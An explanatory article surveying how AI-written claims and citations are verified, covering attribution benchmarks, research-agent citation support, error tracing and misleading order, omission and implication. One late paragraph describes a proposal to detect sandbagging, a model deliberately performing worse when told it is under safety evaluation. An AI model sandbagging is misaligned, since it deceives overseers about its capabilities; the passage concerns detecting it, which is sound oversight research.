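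Citation recall measures how much of the answer has support, which is close to what FActScore calls factual precision. The name is a little confusing, because the metric doesn't measure how much of the relevant evidence the answer includes.

ALCE's scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citations reached 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision, and GPT-4's reached 68.5% and 75.6%. On "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, about half of the two models' output wasn't fully supported by its citations.

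A program can also score almost perfectly on both citation measures by simply copying out the top search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues guard against this by scoring fluency and correctness as well, since a copied passage tends to be too long or to leave out part of the answer.

### How often do verifiers agree with people?

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on seven combined datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scores them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. GPT-3.5 scored only about 80 out of 100 even after training on 13,000 examples. On ExpertQA, a dataset of questions from specialists, no model scored above 62.

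The direction of a verifier's errors matters more for oversight than its score. When GPT-4 answered directly on ExpertQA, it wrongly passed 32.8% of all claims and wrongly rejected 8.0%. Half of the claims were unsupported, so GPT-4 passed about two-thirds of those.

Li and colleagues then read more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds of them, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw an inference that a person would draw. Another 26.8% occurred because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model saw only the excerpt they had copied from it. A better verifier might still get those cases wrong, because the reason for the label may be missing from its input.

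*MiniCheck* introduced a larger collection, LLM-AggreFact, which originally combined ten datasets and has about 13,000 test claims. Language models wrote most of the claims and made the errors on their own, so the errors may be more realistic than ones planted by researchers. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 75.3% and the small MiniCheck model reached 74.7%, but checking the whole test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. Price matters because even one of FActScore's short biographies needs 130 to 205 comparisons between a fact and a passage.

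MiniCheck is a small model trained on artificial examples that GPT-4 wrote. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only in combination, then a document that included them. It also wrote versions of the document that left out one of the two sentences and no longer supported the claim, so MiniCheck had to learn that one missing sentence can change the verdict.

Those results are from 2024, and later verifiers have done better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 verifiers on claims from 14 benchmarks after correcting the labels. OpenAI's o1 came first with a macro-F1 of 88.7 when its prompt included nine worked examples, and such examples helped almost every model. But on CoverBench, which has claims about complex material such as financial tables, o1 scored only 75.1 and a newer, larger version of MiniCheck scored 59.3.

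Citations to video and audio are also hard to verify. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged whether a cited moment in a recording supports a claim. Its best F1 was 73.1, barely above the 72.9 of the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model is not necessarily a much better verifier, at least for recordings.

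Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) instead tests the models that write answers, measuring how accurately they stick to the source material they are given. Google DeepMind (2025) followed it with a suite of four benchmarks and published 3,513 of its examples. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, keeps the rest private and runs the tests, which should make it harder for developers to train on the questions. The headline FACTS Score averages accuracy over all four benchmarks, so it is too broad to show how well a model keeps to a source.

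### When the human label is wrong

A verifier's benchmark score is accurate only if the human labels are right. Seo and colleagues checked the labels on 1,749 claims. They had four language models judge every claim, and at least one model disagreed with the label in 40% of cases. Other models reviewed the reasoning behind the verdicts and kept 344 cases in which it looked sound. Two of the researchers then examined each of these by hand.

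The label was wrong in 117 of the 344 cases, 159 cases were ambiguous, and the models were mistaken in the other 68. So when a model gave a reasonable-looking argument against a human label, the label was clearly right only about one time in five.

Some of the ambiguity comes from background knowledge. One claim mentions the "Red Devils" where the article has "United", and only a reader who knows that both are names for Manchester United will accept it. In other cases the source has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000, so the judgment depends on how exact the number has to be. The two researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, even though they spent about four minutes on each.

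Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the models' ranking. The table shows macro-F1, with each model's rank out of nine in brackets. No model had worked examples in its prompt.

| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected, clear claims | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
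| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place. A small Llama model beat o1 on the ambiguous claims, which suggests that scores on those claims mostly reflect how each benchmark's annotators happened to label them.

The corrected ranking may also be biased. The procedure can only find a wrong label if at least one of the four language models disagreed with it, so mistakes that all four shared with the annotators remain. These mistakes favour verifiers that judge as those four do. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking for fear of bias, but this doesn't remove any advantage that similar large models have over MiniCheck.

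They also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks. They had first thrown out about 42% of the examples because the claims were unclear or impossible to verify, and they never inspected most of the rest by hand.

A gap of one or two points between verifiers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. If a checker can only answer yes or no on an ambiguous claim, such as the one about the Red Devils, its answer depends on an interpretation that the user never sees. A separate "ambiguous" verdict would be more useful to a reviewer.

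### A source the model never used

A cited passage can support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to write the sentence. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from memory, and a program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct as those ChatGPT wrote with passages in its prompt (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was 26.7% instead of 73.6%. Even when the cited passage supported a sentence, ChatGPT had written the sentence without seeing it. Citation recall and precision can't detect this because they compare only the finished sentence with the passage.

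It makes no difference to someone who just wants to know when Lind took her PhD, but it matters to someone trying to find out why the model made a mistake. If the model wrote 1998 from memory and a program then attached a web page with the same misprint, correcting the page wouldn't change what the model writes next time.

A model can also answer correctly but cite badly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 86.0% of the questions correctly on Video-MMMU, a test that uses educational videos. When people checked its citations to moments in the videos, it scored only 24.8 out of 100 on a combination of citation precision and recall. Wan and colleagues had annotators check only ten answers per model on this test, so the citation score is rough, but the gap is very large.

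### Research agents: working links, weak support

Deep research agents search the web many times and write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. They work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. Their program extracts every cited sentence from a report, downloads the cited page and runs three tests:

1. Does the link open?
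2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence? A language model decides.
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence? A language model decides this too, and counts facts that are contradicted, absent or uncertain as failures.

The table shows 8 of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
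| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The links from all eleven closed models worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the sentences. A reader who clicks on a few links and finds pages on the right subject will greatly overestimate how well the pages support the text. Newer models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. All of these models are several releases old by now.

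Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited sentences with at most 2 calls, 45.9% with 10, and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The average fall in support is 42 percentage points, which the paper gives as "approximately 42%". They attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has collected facts from many pages mixes up which page each fact came from.

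### Can those support rates be right?

Some features of the design probably make the support rates too low. For example, the program assumes that a citation at the end of a passage covers every uncited sentence before it. If a model writes three sentences of its own reasoning, then one fact with a link, the program tests all four sentences against the linked page. This matches how some models cite, but it lowers the support rates of models whose citations cover only the sentence they are attached to.

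The program also compares each sentence with one page at a time. ALCE checks a sentence against all its citations together, so it counts the claim that Lind moved to Toronto two years after her PhD as supported. In Onweller and colleagues' test, that sentence would fail twice, once against the Uppsala source and once against the staff directory. A model that makes more searches can combine more sources in a sentence, so comparing pages separately could explain part of the fall as search depth increases.

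For the relevance test, the program cut pages to 5,000 characters, so the judge saw only part of a typical long article. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether they did the same for the test of facts. If they did, any fact after the cutoff counted as absent.

They don't name the judge model. They calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but give no rate of agreement with people. That makes the support rates hard to interpret. Let $p$ be the true share of supported sentences, $a$ the share of supported sentences that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. The measured rate is then

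$$
o=pa+(1-p)(1-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{o+b-1}{a+b-1}.
$$

If the judge is right 85% of the time on both supported and unsupported sentences, the measured range of 39 to 77% corresponds to true rates of about 34 to 88%. If the judge is stricter, passing 80% of supported sentences and rejecting 95% of unsupported ones, the same scores correspond to true rates of 45 to 96%. In both cases the order of the models stays the same if the judge treats them all alike, so the ranking is more reliable than the measured rates.

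Each model also probably answered only 30 research questions, although the paper describes 130. The share of questions for which each model produced valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and several of these values are impossible with 130 questions.

None of this removes the gap between relevance and support. Even under the stricter judge, GPT-5 Mini's citations would fail more than half the time. The fall with search depth is less certain, because there are no counts of the citations behind each point, and two calls can't have produced many.

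Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, points to another possible reason for the fall. This experiment used one small model that runs on a laptop and varied how much of each source it could read while writing. With 400 characters per source, the sources supported 45% of its cited claims, and with 1,500 characters they supported 58%. An agent that collects more pages may have less room for each one, and would then write about pages that it has barely read. (Chaganti didn't test larger models or vary the number of searches, so this is only a guess about GPT-5.4.)

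The same experiment distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the model found the right source. In a second condition, Chaganti gave the model exactly the papers that experts had cited on the topic. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each, support was again 58%. But when it had to search for itself, it cited only about 40% of the experts' papers, however much of each source it could read. A report can therefore score well on support while leaving out most of the important evidence.

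### Where do the errors enter?

A research agent is often several models in a chain. One searches and summarises pages, another writes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and tries to find the stage where each error entered.

They test a sentence against the material given to the model that wrote it, not the whole web. A language model looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If there aren't enough, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If the only supporting passages had no citations, the error is "uncited input reliance". If the passages are fine but the sentence has no citation, it is an "uncited output", and if it has only some of the citations it needs, it has "insufficient citations". When the orchestrator passes every test, the program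 goes back and tests the model that wrote the supporting passage.

The evaluation covered three open systems on 20 research tasks. The results for Nvidia's AI-Q show why it helps to examine the stages separately.

| Stage in AI-Q | Sentences or snippets with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snippets from one page | 3.8% | none |
| Search summaries over several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
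| Research notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The program attributes most errors to the orchestrator, although the note-writer makes more mistakes. This is partly because much of what the note-writer produces never reaches the report, and partly because the program starts at the last step and stops at the first error it finds. If the note-writer invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it but drops the citation, the program records only the orchestrator's missing citation. The 84.7% figure is therefore better read as the share of errors that someone could catch by checking the last step.

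The systems also differed in the kinds of errors they made. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and most of the others were faulty citations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model at every stage, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise but invented statistic attributed to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model explains this difference better than the design of the chain, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

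Their judge is far from perfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

The diagnosis suggested two simple fixes. One gave the orchestrator exact snippets instead of notes, and the other added an instruction not to use uncited information. Each raised AI-Q's citation recall by about 5 points on 50 tasks, from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors on these averages are 3 to 4 points, so the gains are promising but could be partly due to chance.

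*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. In runs by Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. But it groups errors from the whole process by when they happened, while Hirsch and colleagues study different systems and group errors in the finished report by which component made them. Both findings can be true, because an agent that picks the wrong Mara Lind in its first search will write pages of mistaken notes, and the orchestrator may still lose half the citations at the end.

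*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) traces errors through any process that produces intermediate texts, such as a book summary built from chapter summaries. It takes a claim from the final text, looks for evidence in the texts just before it, and works back towards the source. Suppose the book summary gives 1998 for Lind's PhD, the chapter summary also gives 1998, and the chapter gives 1999. The chapter summary is the earliest text that supports the claim, so the error was introduced there. At each step the model picks evidence by sentence number, and a program discards any number that doesn't exist. A reviewer who follows the trail therefore reads only sentences that are in the texts.

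The system was tested on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. A setting determines how many steps in a row must fail before the system stops processing a claim.

| Setting and test | Unsupported claims found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, books | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Three failures, books | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| One failure, news | 89.8% | 55.1% |
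| Three failures, news | 55.9% | 84.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro found only 31.2% of the unsupported claims when given a whole book and asked for a verdict, so the step-by-step search is a real improvement. But on the news articles, depending on the setting, a reviewer gets either a list in which nearly half of the flags are false alarms or one with far fewer false alarms that misses 44% of the unsupported claims.

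## Which errors can the fields not represent?

A checker can extract every unit correctly, find good evidence for each one and still pass a misleading text. This happens when the units have no field for the misleading part, such as the order of two events or a fact that the writer left out. A more accurate extractor or verifier doesn't help with such errors. The check has to look at something else to catch them, which always has a drawback.

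### Same units, same verdict

Suppose a longer source on Mara Lind records that she accepted a post in Toronto in 1999, that her department in Uppsala held a fraud inquiry into one of her colleagues in 2000, and that she moved in 2001. One biography mentions the inquiry in a chapter on the department and the move in a chapter on her career. Another has the sentence "Lind moved to Toronto in 2001, after the fraud inquiry of 2000," and many of its readers will conclude that she was a suspect. Yet an extractor can take the same two claims from both biographies, and the source supports each one: the department held a fraud inquiry in 2000, and Lind moved to Toronto in 2001.

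Let $E(t)$ be the units that the extractor takes from a text $t$, and let $V$ be the verifier together with the rule that combines its verdicts. The check sees only the units and a source $S$, so for any two texts

$$E(t_1)=E(t_2)\;\Rightarrow\;V(E(t_1),S)=V(E(t_2),S).$$

If $t_1$ is fair and $t_2$ is misleading, the check is wrong about one of them, however good the extractor and verifier are. Repeating the check and taking a vote doesn't help, because both texts have the same chance of passing each time.

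How much this matters depends on how common misleading texts are. If 90% of the texts that yield a given set of units are fair, the best policy is to pass them all. The check will then be right for 90% of them and miss every misleading one, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that the check catches misleading texts.

A better extractor can fix an extraction mistake, such as leaving the year empty when the schema has a field for it. But if the fair text and the misleading one would give the same units even when the extractor follows its instructions perfectly, only different units can help. Sometimes the change is easy, as when a designer puts "PhD" and "1998" in one record instead of checking them separately.

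Free-form claims can also miss errors that a text only implies, even though a sentence can express almost anything. If an extractor wrote "The inquiry made Lind leave", the verifier would reject it. But the biography never states this, and extracted claims must be faithful to the text. A more faithful extractor will therefore leave out implied claims more reliably.

### Order and cause

Changing the order of true events can change who seems to be to blame. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman who leaves a violent man and later goes out with someone else. If an account puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

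The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 literary texts and television transcripts, each with a summary. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. The four difficulty levels differ in the share of event pairs that are reversed, which is 80 to 90% at the easiest level and 5 to 15% at the hardest. In a summary with ten events, and so 45 pairs, the hardest level reverses three to six pairs. Two annotators checked 200 of the shuffled summaries and judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of them at every level.

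The measure is AUC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen misleading one. Ties count as half, so a checker that always gives both the same score gets 50 out of 100.

| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
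| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance, as expected from the same-units argument, since it checks each fact alone. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that compares the whole summary with the source, because that comparison includes the order too. GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge of whole summaries than inside FActScore, but 64 is still poor, and a single score for a whole summary doesn't show a reviewer where the errors are.

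The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better at it, but the underlying weakness remains. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), 12 of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of unsupported rumours after reading only truthful posts.

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, adds order to the units. It separates event facts, such as Lind's move, from descriptive facts, such as her being a chemist, and checks each against the source. It then sorts the correct event facts twice, once as the source orders them and once as the text does. The score is

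$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of event and descriptive facts that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

Suppose a biography says that Lind is a chemist, that her department held a fraud inquiry, that she then accepted a post in Toronto, and that she moved there. Each of the four facts is correct on its own, so FActScore gives the biography 100%. But she accepted the post before the inquiry, so one of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order and $S_{EO}$ is 2/3. With $\alpha=3/4$, DoveScore is $0.75\times 0.67+0.25=0.75$.

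On MontageLie, DoveScore beats the best earlier method that splits texts by more than 8 points. It beats the whole-text judge by only 1 point, and at the hardest level it does slightly worse. Its main advantage over that judge is that it can show a reviewer which events are out of order. But the score doesn't reflect which reversals matter, so swapping two unrelated events lowers it as much as swapping the inquiry and the job offer.

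An order field also misses the problem in the sentence that started this discussion. Lind did move to Toronto after the fraud inquiry, so the sentence passes the check, but it misleads by suggesting that he moved because of the inquiry. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a similar sentence: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers normally assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision, though neither is part of the literal meaning of "and".

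Adding a field for causes is the obvious next step. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a language model labels the relation between two events as cause, intend, prevent, enable or no relation. The researchers checked 40 samples by hand and found 33 correct. A short biography with ten events has 45 pairs of events, so at that rate a checker that labelled every pair would get about eight wrong.

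Even perfect labels wouldn't settle the case of the inquiry. If the extractor labels the relation stated in the text, the label is "no relation", which matches the source. If it labels the relation readers will assume, the label is "cause", and the check correctly raises an alarm. But the extractor is then predicting how people read, which is much less certain than extracting what is written.

False links are easier to catch when the text states them outright. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. A cause field would catch the false link between these two true facts, since the extractor can find the word "because" in the text.

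### Two people under one name

Chiang and Lee focus mainly on texts that merge people who share a name. Dick Hanley the swimmer was born in 1936, and Dick Hanley the American football figure died in 1970. A Llama model combined the swimmer's birth and the football figure's death in a single biography, describing a man who never existed. The biography's FActScore is still 100%, because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

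The same could happen with the two chemists called Mara Lind. One might have taken her PhD at Uppsala and the other moved to Toronto. A text that clearly describes two women can then yield the same claims as a text that describes one, because every claim is recorded as being about "Mara Lind".

D-FActScore repairs this by grouping the claims before checking them. Claims go into the same group $A_i$ if a reader who knows nothing else would take them to be about the same person. The program then finds the one Wikipedia page $e_i$ that best fits the group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. For a text with $T$ claims in $N$ groups,

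$$\text{D-FActScore}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\{a\in A_i : e_i \text{ supports } a\}\right|.$$

To test this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and had models write a biography for each name from retrieved passages. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
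| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |

Llama was ahead of Tulu on the first measure and behind it on the second, because it copied sentences accurately without distinguishing which person each was about. These are 2023 models tested on deliberately confusing names, so newer models may merge people less often. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly, but measured only about half the drop that annotators found for Llama.

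A better schema repairs this loss more completely than any other in this section. Each record needs an identifier for the person, much as a DOI identifies a paper. The right identifier is hard to find when the person is obscure. Chiang and Lee mention a doctoral student with no Wikipedia page, for whom a program would first have to work out which online profiles belong to the same person.

### What the text leaves out

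Suppose a model writes that Lind published a celebrated paper on catalysts in 2003 but omits that she retracted it in 2005. Every claim in the text has support. A fair biography would include the retraction as an extra claim, so the two texts would yield different units. Both would still pass, because the check looks for evidence for each claim in a text but doesn't search the source for claims the text omits.

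Asking a model to read both documents and report anything missing works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes that AI software drafts from recordings of consultations. Omissions make up 54 to 86% of errors in such notes, according to three audits they cite. They built 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error and measured how often a model acting as judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Across eight designs, the judges did so in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't produce a usable detector.

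They say this is because an omission leaves no words for the judge to examine. So they had a model first list the facts that the consultation established, then look for each one in the note. This is a structured extraction check with the source and the text swapped. One version caught 25% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. A cheaper version, which does everything in a single prompt, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. This is an improvement, but most omissions still went undetected.

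The reversed check also needs someone to decide which missing facts matter. A short biography of Lind has to leave out nearly everything in a long source, and most of that is harmless. Two leading models that graded the importance of clinical details agreed barely more often than chance would produce. A written rubric raised agreement considerably, but a rubric for clinical notes won't help with biographies or audit reports. (Doctors don't seem to share the judges' difficulty. In a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught omissions about as often as they caught other errors.)

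Another approach is to compare the impressions that two texts leave instead of listing their facts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,000 news previews, each a headline and an image. In one case, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article emphasises public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. For every preview, a model described what readers would conclude from the preview alone and what they would conclude from the whole article. The preview counted as misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially. Human annotators agreed with these labels more than 94% of the time.

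The best standard model in the test was Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model. It classified 86% of previews correctly, and 96% of the previews it flagged were misleading, but it missed 24% of the misleading previews. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 58%. After training on the two imagined readings, the small model missed only 12%, though its flags became somewhat less reliable. So models can learn to detect at least some omissions when they have the complete article.

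These figures probably overstate how well the models perform. Li and colleagues kept a preview only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 gave it the same label, which removed many borderline cases. Half of the remaining previews were misleading, a far higher share than in most collections of text. However, they tested only open models, and the leading closed ones might do better.

All of this assumes a complete source exists. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a news story with similar stories from the previous few days to find what the story may have left out. Adding this information to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 by 5.4 points on average. This comparison helps with widely reported events but does little for a first report, or for a chemist whom only one source describes.

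### Strength, scope and opinion

Language models often drop hedges when they shorten a statement. If the source reads "Lind's results suggest that the catalyst may lower costs" and the model writes that her results show it does, a record of the form (catalyst, lowers, costs) fits both statements. People make this mistake too. Fox and colleagues found that clinicians had recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis in their notes.

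A designer can add a field for certainty, but its values are hard to define. It's easy to separate "shows" from "may", but much harder to say whether "suggests" is weaker than "indicates". Understatement also misleads. If Lind has a PhD, readers told that she "may have a PhD" will think there is some doubt about it, even though the statement is strictly compatible with her having one.

Words such as "first" and "most" compare the subject of a claim with others. Suppose the source describes Lind as the first chemist in her research group to work on a catalyst, and the model calls her the first chemist ever to work on it. The fields for person, subject and year all match. Adding a field for "first" would show what needs checking, but no source about Lind can settle it, because the claim is also about every chemist before her.

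Some scope errors are easy to catch once the schema can represent them. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial agent that reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority. A check on the number alone would accept the sentence, but a program that stores "majority" as "more than 50%" would reject it. "Unemployment is falling" is harder to check, because whether it is true depends on the period and on which revision of the statistics one uses. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, reports that no accepted formal notation exists for the period that such a sentence covers.

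The agent then concluded that Apple's lease schedule minimises near-term pressure on its cash. That is a judgment, so it can't be looked up in a source. VeriScore and Claimify skip opinions, so they would extract the same claims from two texts that otherwise agree, even if one called Lind the most gifted chemist of her generation and the other called her overrated.

Forecasts have the same problem until their date arrives. A schema can store a forecast with its probability and deadline so that someone can score it later, and a check can confirm the figures it is based on, but a reviewer still cannot tell from these whether to believe the forecast.

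### Translating claims into logic or code

A more ambitious reply replaces the fields with a formal language in which a program can calculate and prove things. This works very well for one kind of claim. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks answers to numerical questions about American company accounts, which companies file with a machine-readable tag on every figure. It looks up the tagged figures, takes the formula from the filing or from a list of standard definitions, and passes everything to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

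One of their examples asks for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025. The filing gives 34,550 million dollars for research and development and 27,601 million for selling and administration. If $a$ is the model's answer in millions, the conditions are

$$x_1=34{,}550,\quad x_2=27{,}601,\quad v=x_1+x_2,\quad |v-a|\le 0.5.$$

An answer of 62,151 satisfies all the conditions. If the model gives 57,467, the figure for 2024, the solver finds a contradiction and can report which conditions conflict. If the system can't find a figure or a formula, it abstains.

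Hall and colleagues' test set has 600 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92 of them wrong, and VeriFin accepted none of those 92 answers, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and all 92. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of six models and three test sets. The 600 questions suit VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the same declared calculations it uses, but it didn't have this advantage on the other two test sets.

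The drawback of VeriFin is that it rejects many answers or leaves them undecided. On the 600 questions, it rejected 37 to 73 right answers, depending on the model, and for the weakest model it rejected 73 and accepted only 35. On the other two sets, it abstained on 18% to 51% of questions. People also had to compile the list of 59 financial measures and 126 concepts it depends on, including 19 measures specifically for one of the test sets.

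Guan and colleagues extend this approach to longer answers. Their system, FinVerify, also checks whether information was public by the relevant date, whether two figures are comparable, and whether the agent used the right definition. On VeriFin's questions, 99.8% of the answers it accepted were right. On open-ended answers from financial agents, 76.7% were right, compared with 56.4% for a language model judge. Of 190 wrong open-ended answers, a language model attributed only two to errors in arithmetic or accounting identities, and most of the rest to missing or unsuitable evidence.

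A solver's proof covers only the formula it receives, and someone or something first has to translate the sentence into that formula. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a bad translation can produce a "confidently wrong certificate", which is worse than an ordinary mistake because it looks trustworthy. VeriFin once tested a correct answer about 2025 against figures for 2026 and raised a false alarm. If the answer had been wrong but happened to fit the 2026 figures, the same error would have produced a proof.

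*Foundation Models for Oversight*, a proposal from the AI research organisation Transluce, would use code to check claims about how a model behaves. One such claim is that a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs badly on a test. To check this, a program would generate a set of tasks and give them to the model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. A second model would rate the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program would report sandbagging if the average was more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Transluce calls such programs "Pythonic world models", after the programming language Python, and hopes to train an oversight model on the results of a vast number of them.

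This approach is attractive because a reviewer can rerun the experiment instead of trusting a claim about the model. Transluce hypothesizes that code can express any well-defined oversight question. That is plausible, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as sandbagging, and the program decides this with a threshold of 1.5 points and another model's judgment. A model that holds back on purpose and one that is merely confused by the unfamiliar label could produce the same gap, and the program would give both the same verdict. So far the proposal is only a plan, with no results from a trained system.

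### Checking what readers will infer

Logic can't detect misleading implications, because a statement that follows from true premises can still suggest something false. Chan and colleagues start from the premise that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It follows that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up by 10%, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. But readers of the second sentence will think that other countries may be affected, which the premise doesn't support. Similarly, "Lind took her PhD at Uppsala or Stockholm" follows from the fact that she took it at Uppsala, so a solver would approve it.

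They propose "claim expansion" as a remedy. A language model lists the conclusions that people are likely to draw from a claim, the system checks each one, and the claim's score is the share that it can verify. For the sentence about Lind's move, the list might be:

- The inquiry took place before Lind left.
- Lind was a subject of the inquiry.
- The inquiry made Lind leave.

Only the first has support, so the sentence scores one out of three. This seems the most promising reply to the case of the inquiry, because it lets a verifier test the implied claims and makes clear that they are predictions about readers, not extracts from the text.

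Chan and colleagues report no experiment, but Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, provides some evidence that models can do the first step. Yi collected public statements that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and recorded for each what a reader would probably conclude and what the evidence justifies. One post compares American poverty rates under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Its figures are accurate, but it leads readers to credit one president's policies and blame the other's, giving too little weight to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Most of the misleading statements in the collection involved problems such as unsupported inference, exaggeration or omission rather than outright fabrication.

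Yi tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the statements with little context. The models could often identify the conclusion a reader would draw, but they had much more trouble identifying how the statement misled, especially when the cause was missing or displaced information. The first result is encouraging for claim expansion, which needs only the conclusion. However, fact-checkers had chosen these statements because they looked doubtful, and the implications of an ordinary report may be harder to spot.

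Checking inferences produces more false alarms and takes more work. Even fair sentences lead some readers to conclusions the source doesn't support, so a checker that tests every possible inference will flag nearly everything. Models may also invent inferences that no reader would draw, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Each inference needs its own search and verdict, and an inference about someone's motives may be impossible to check.

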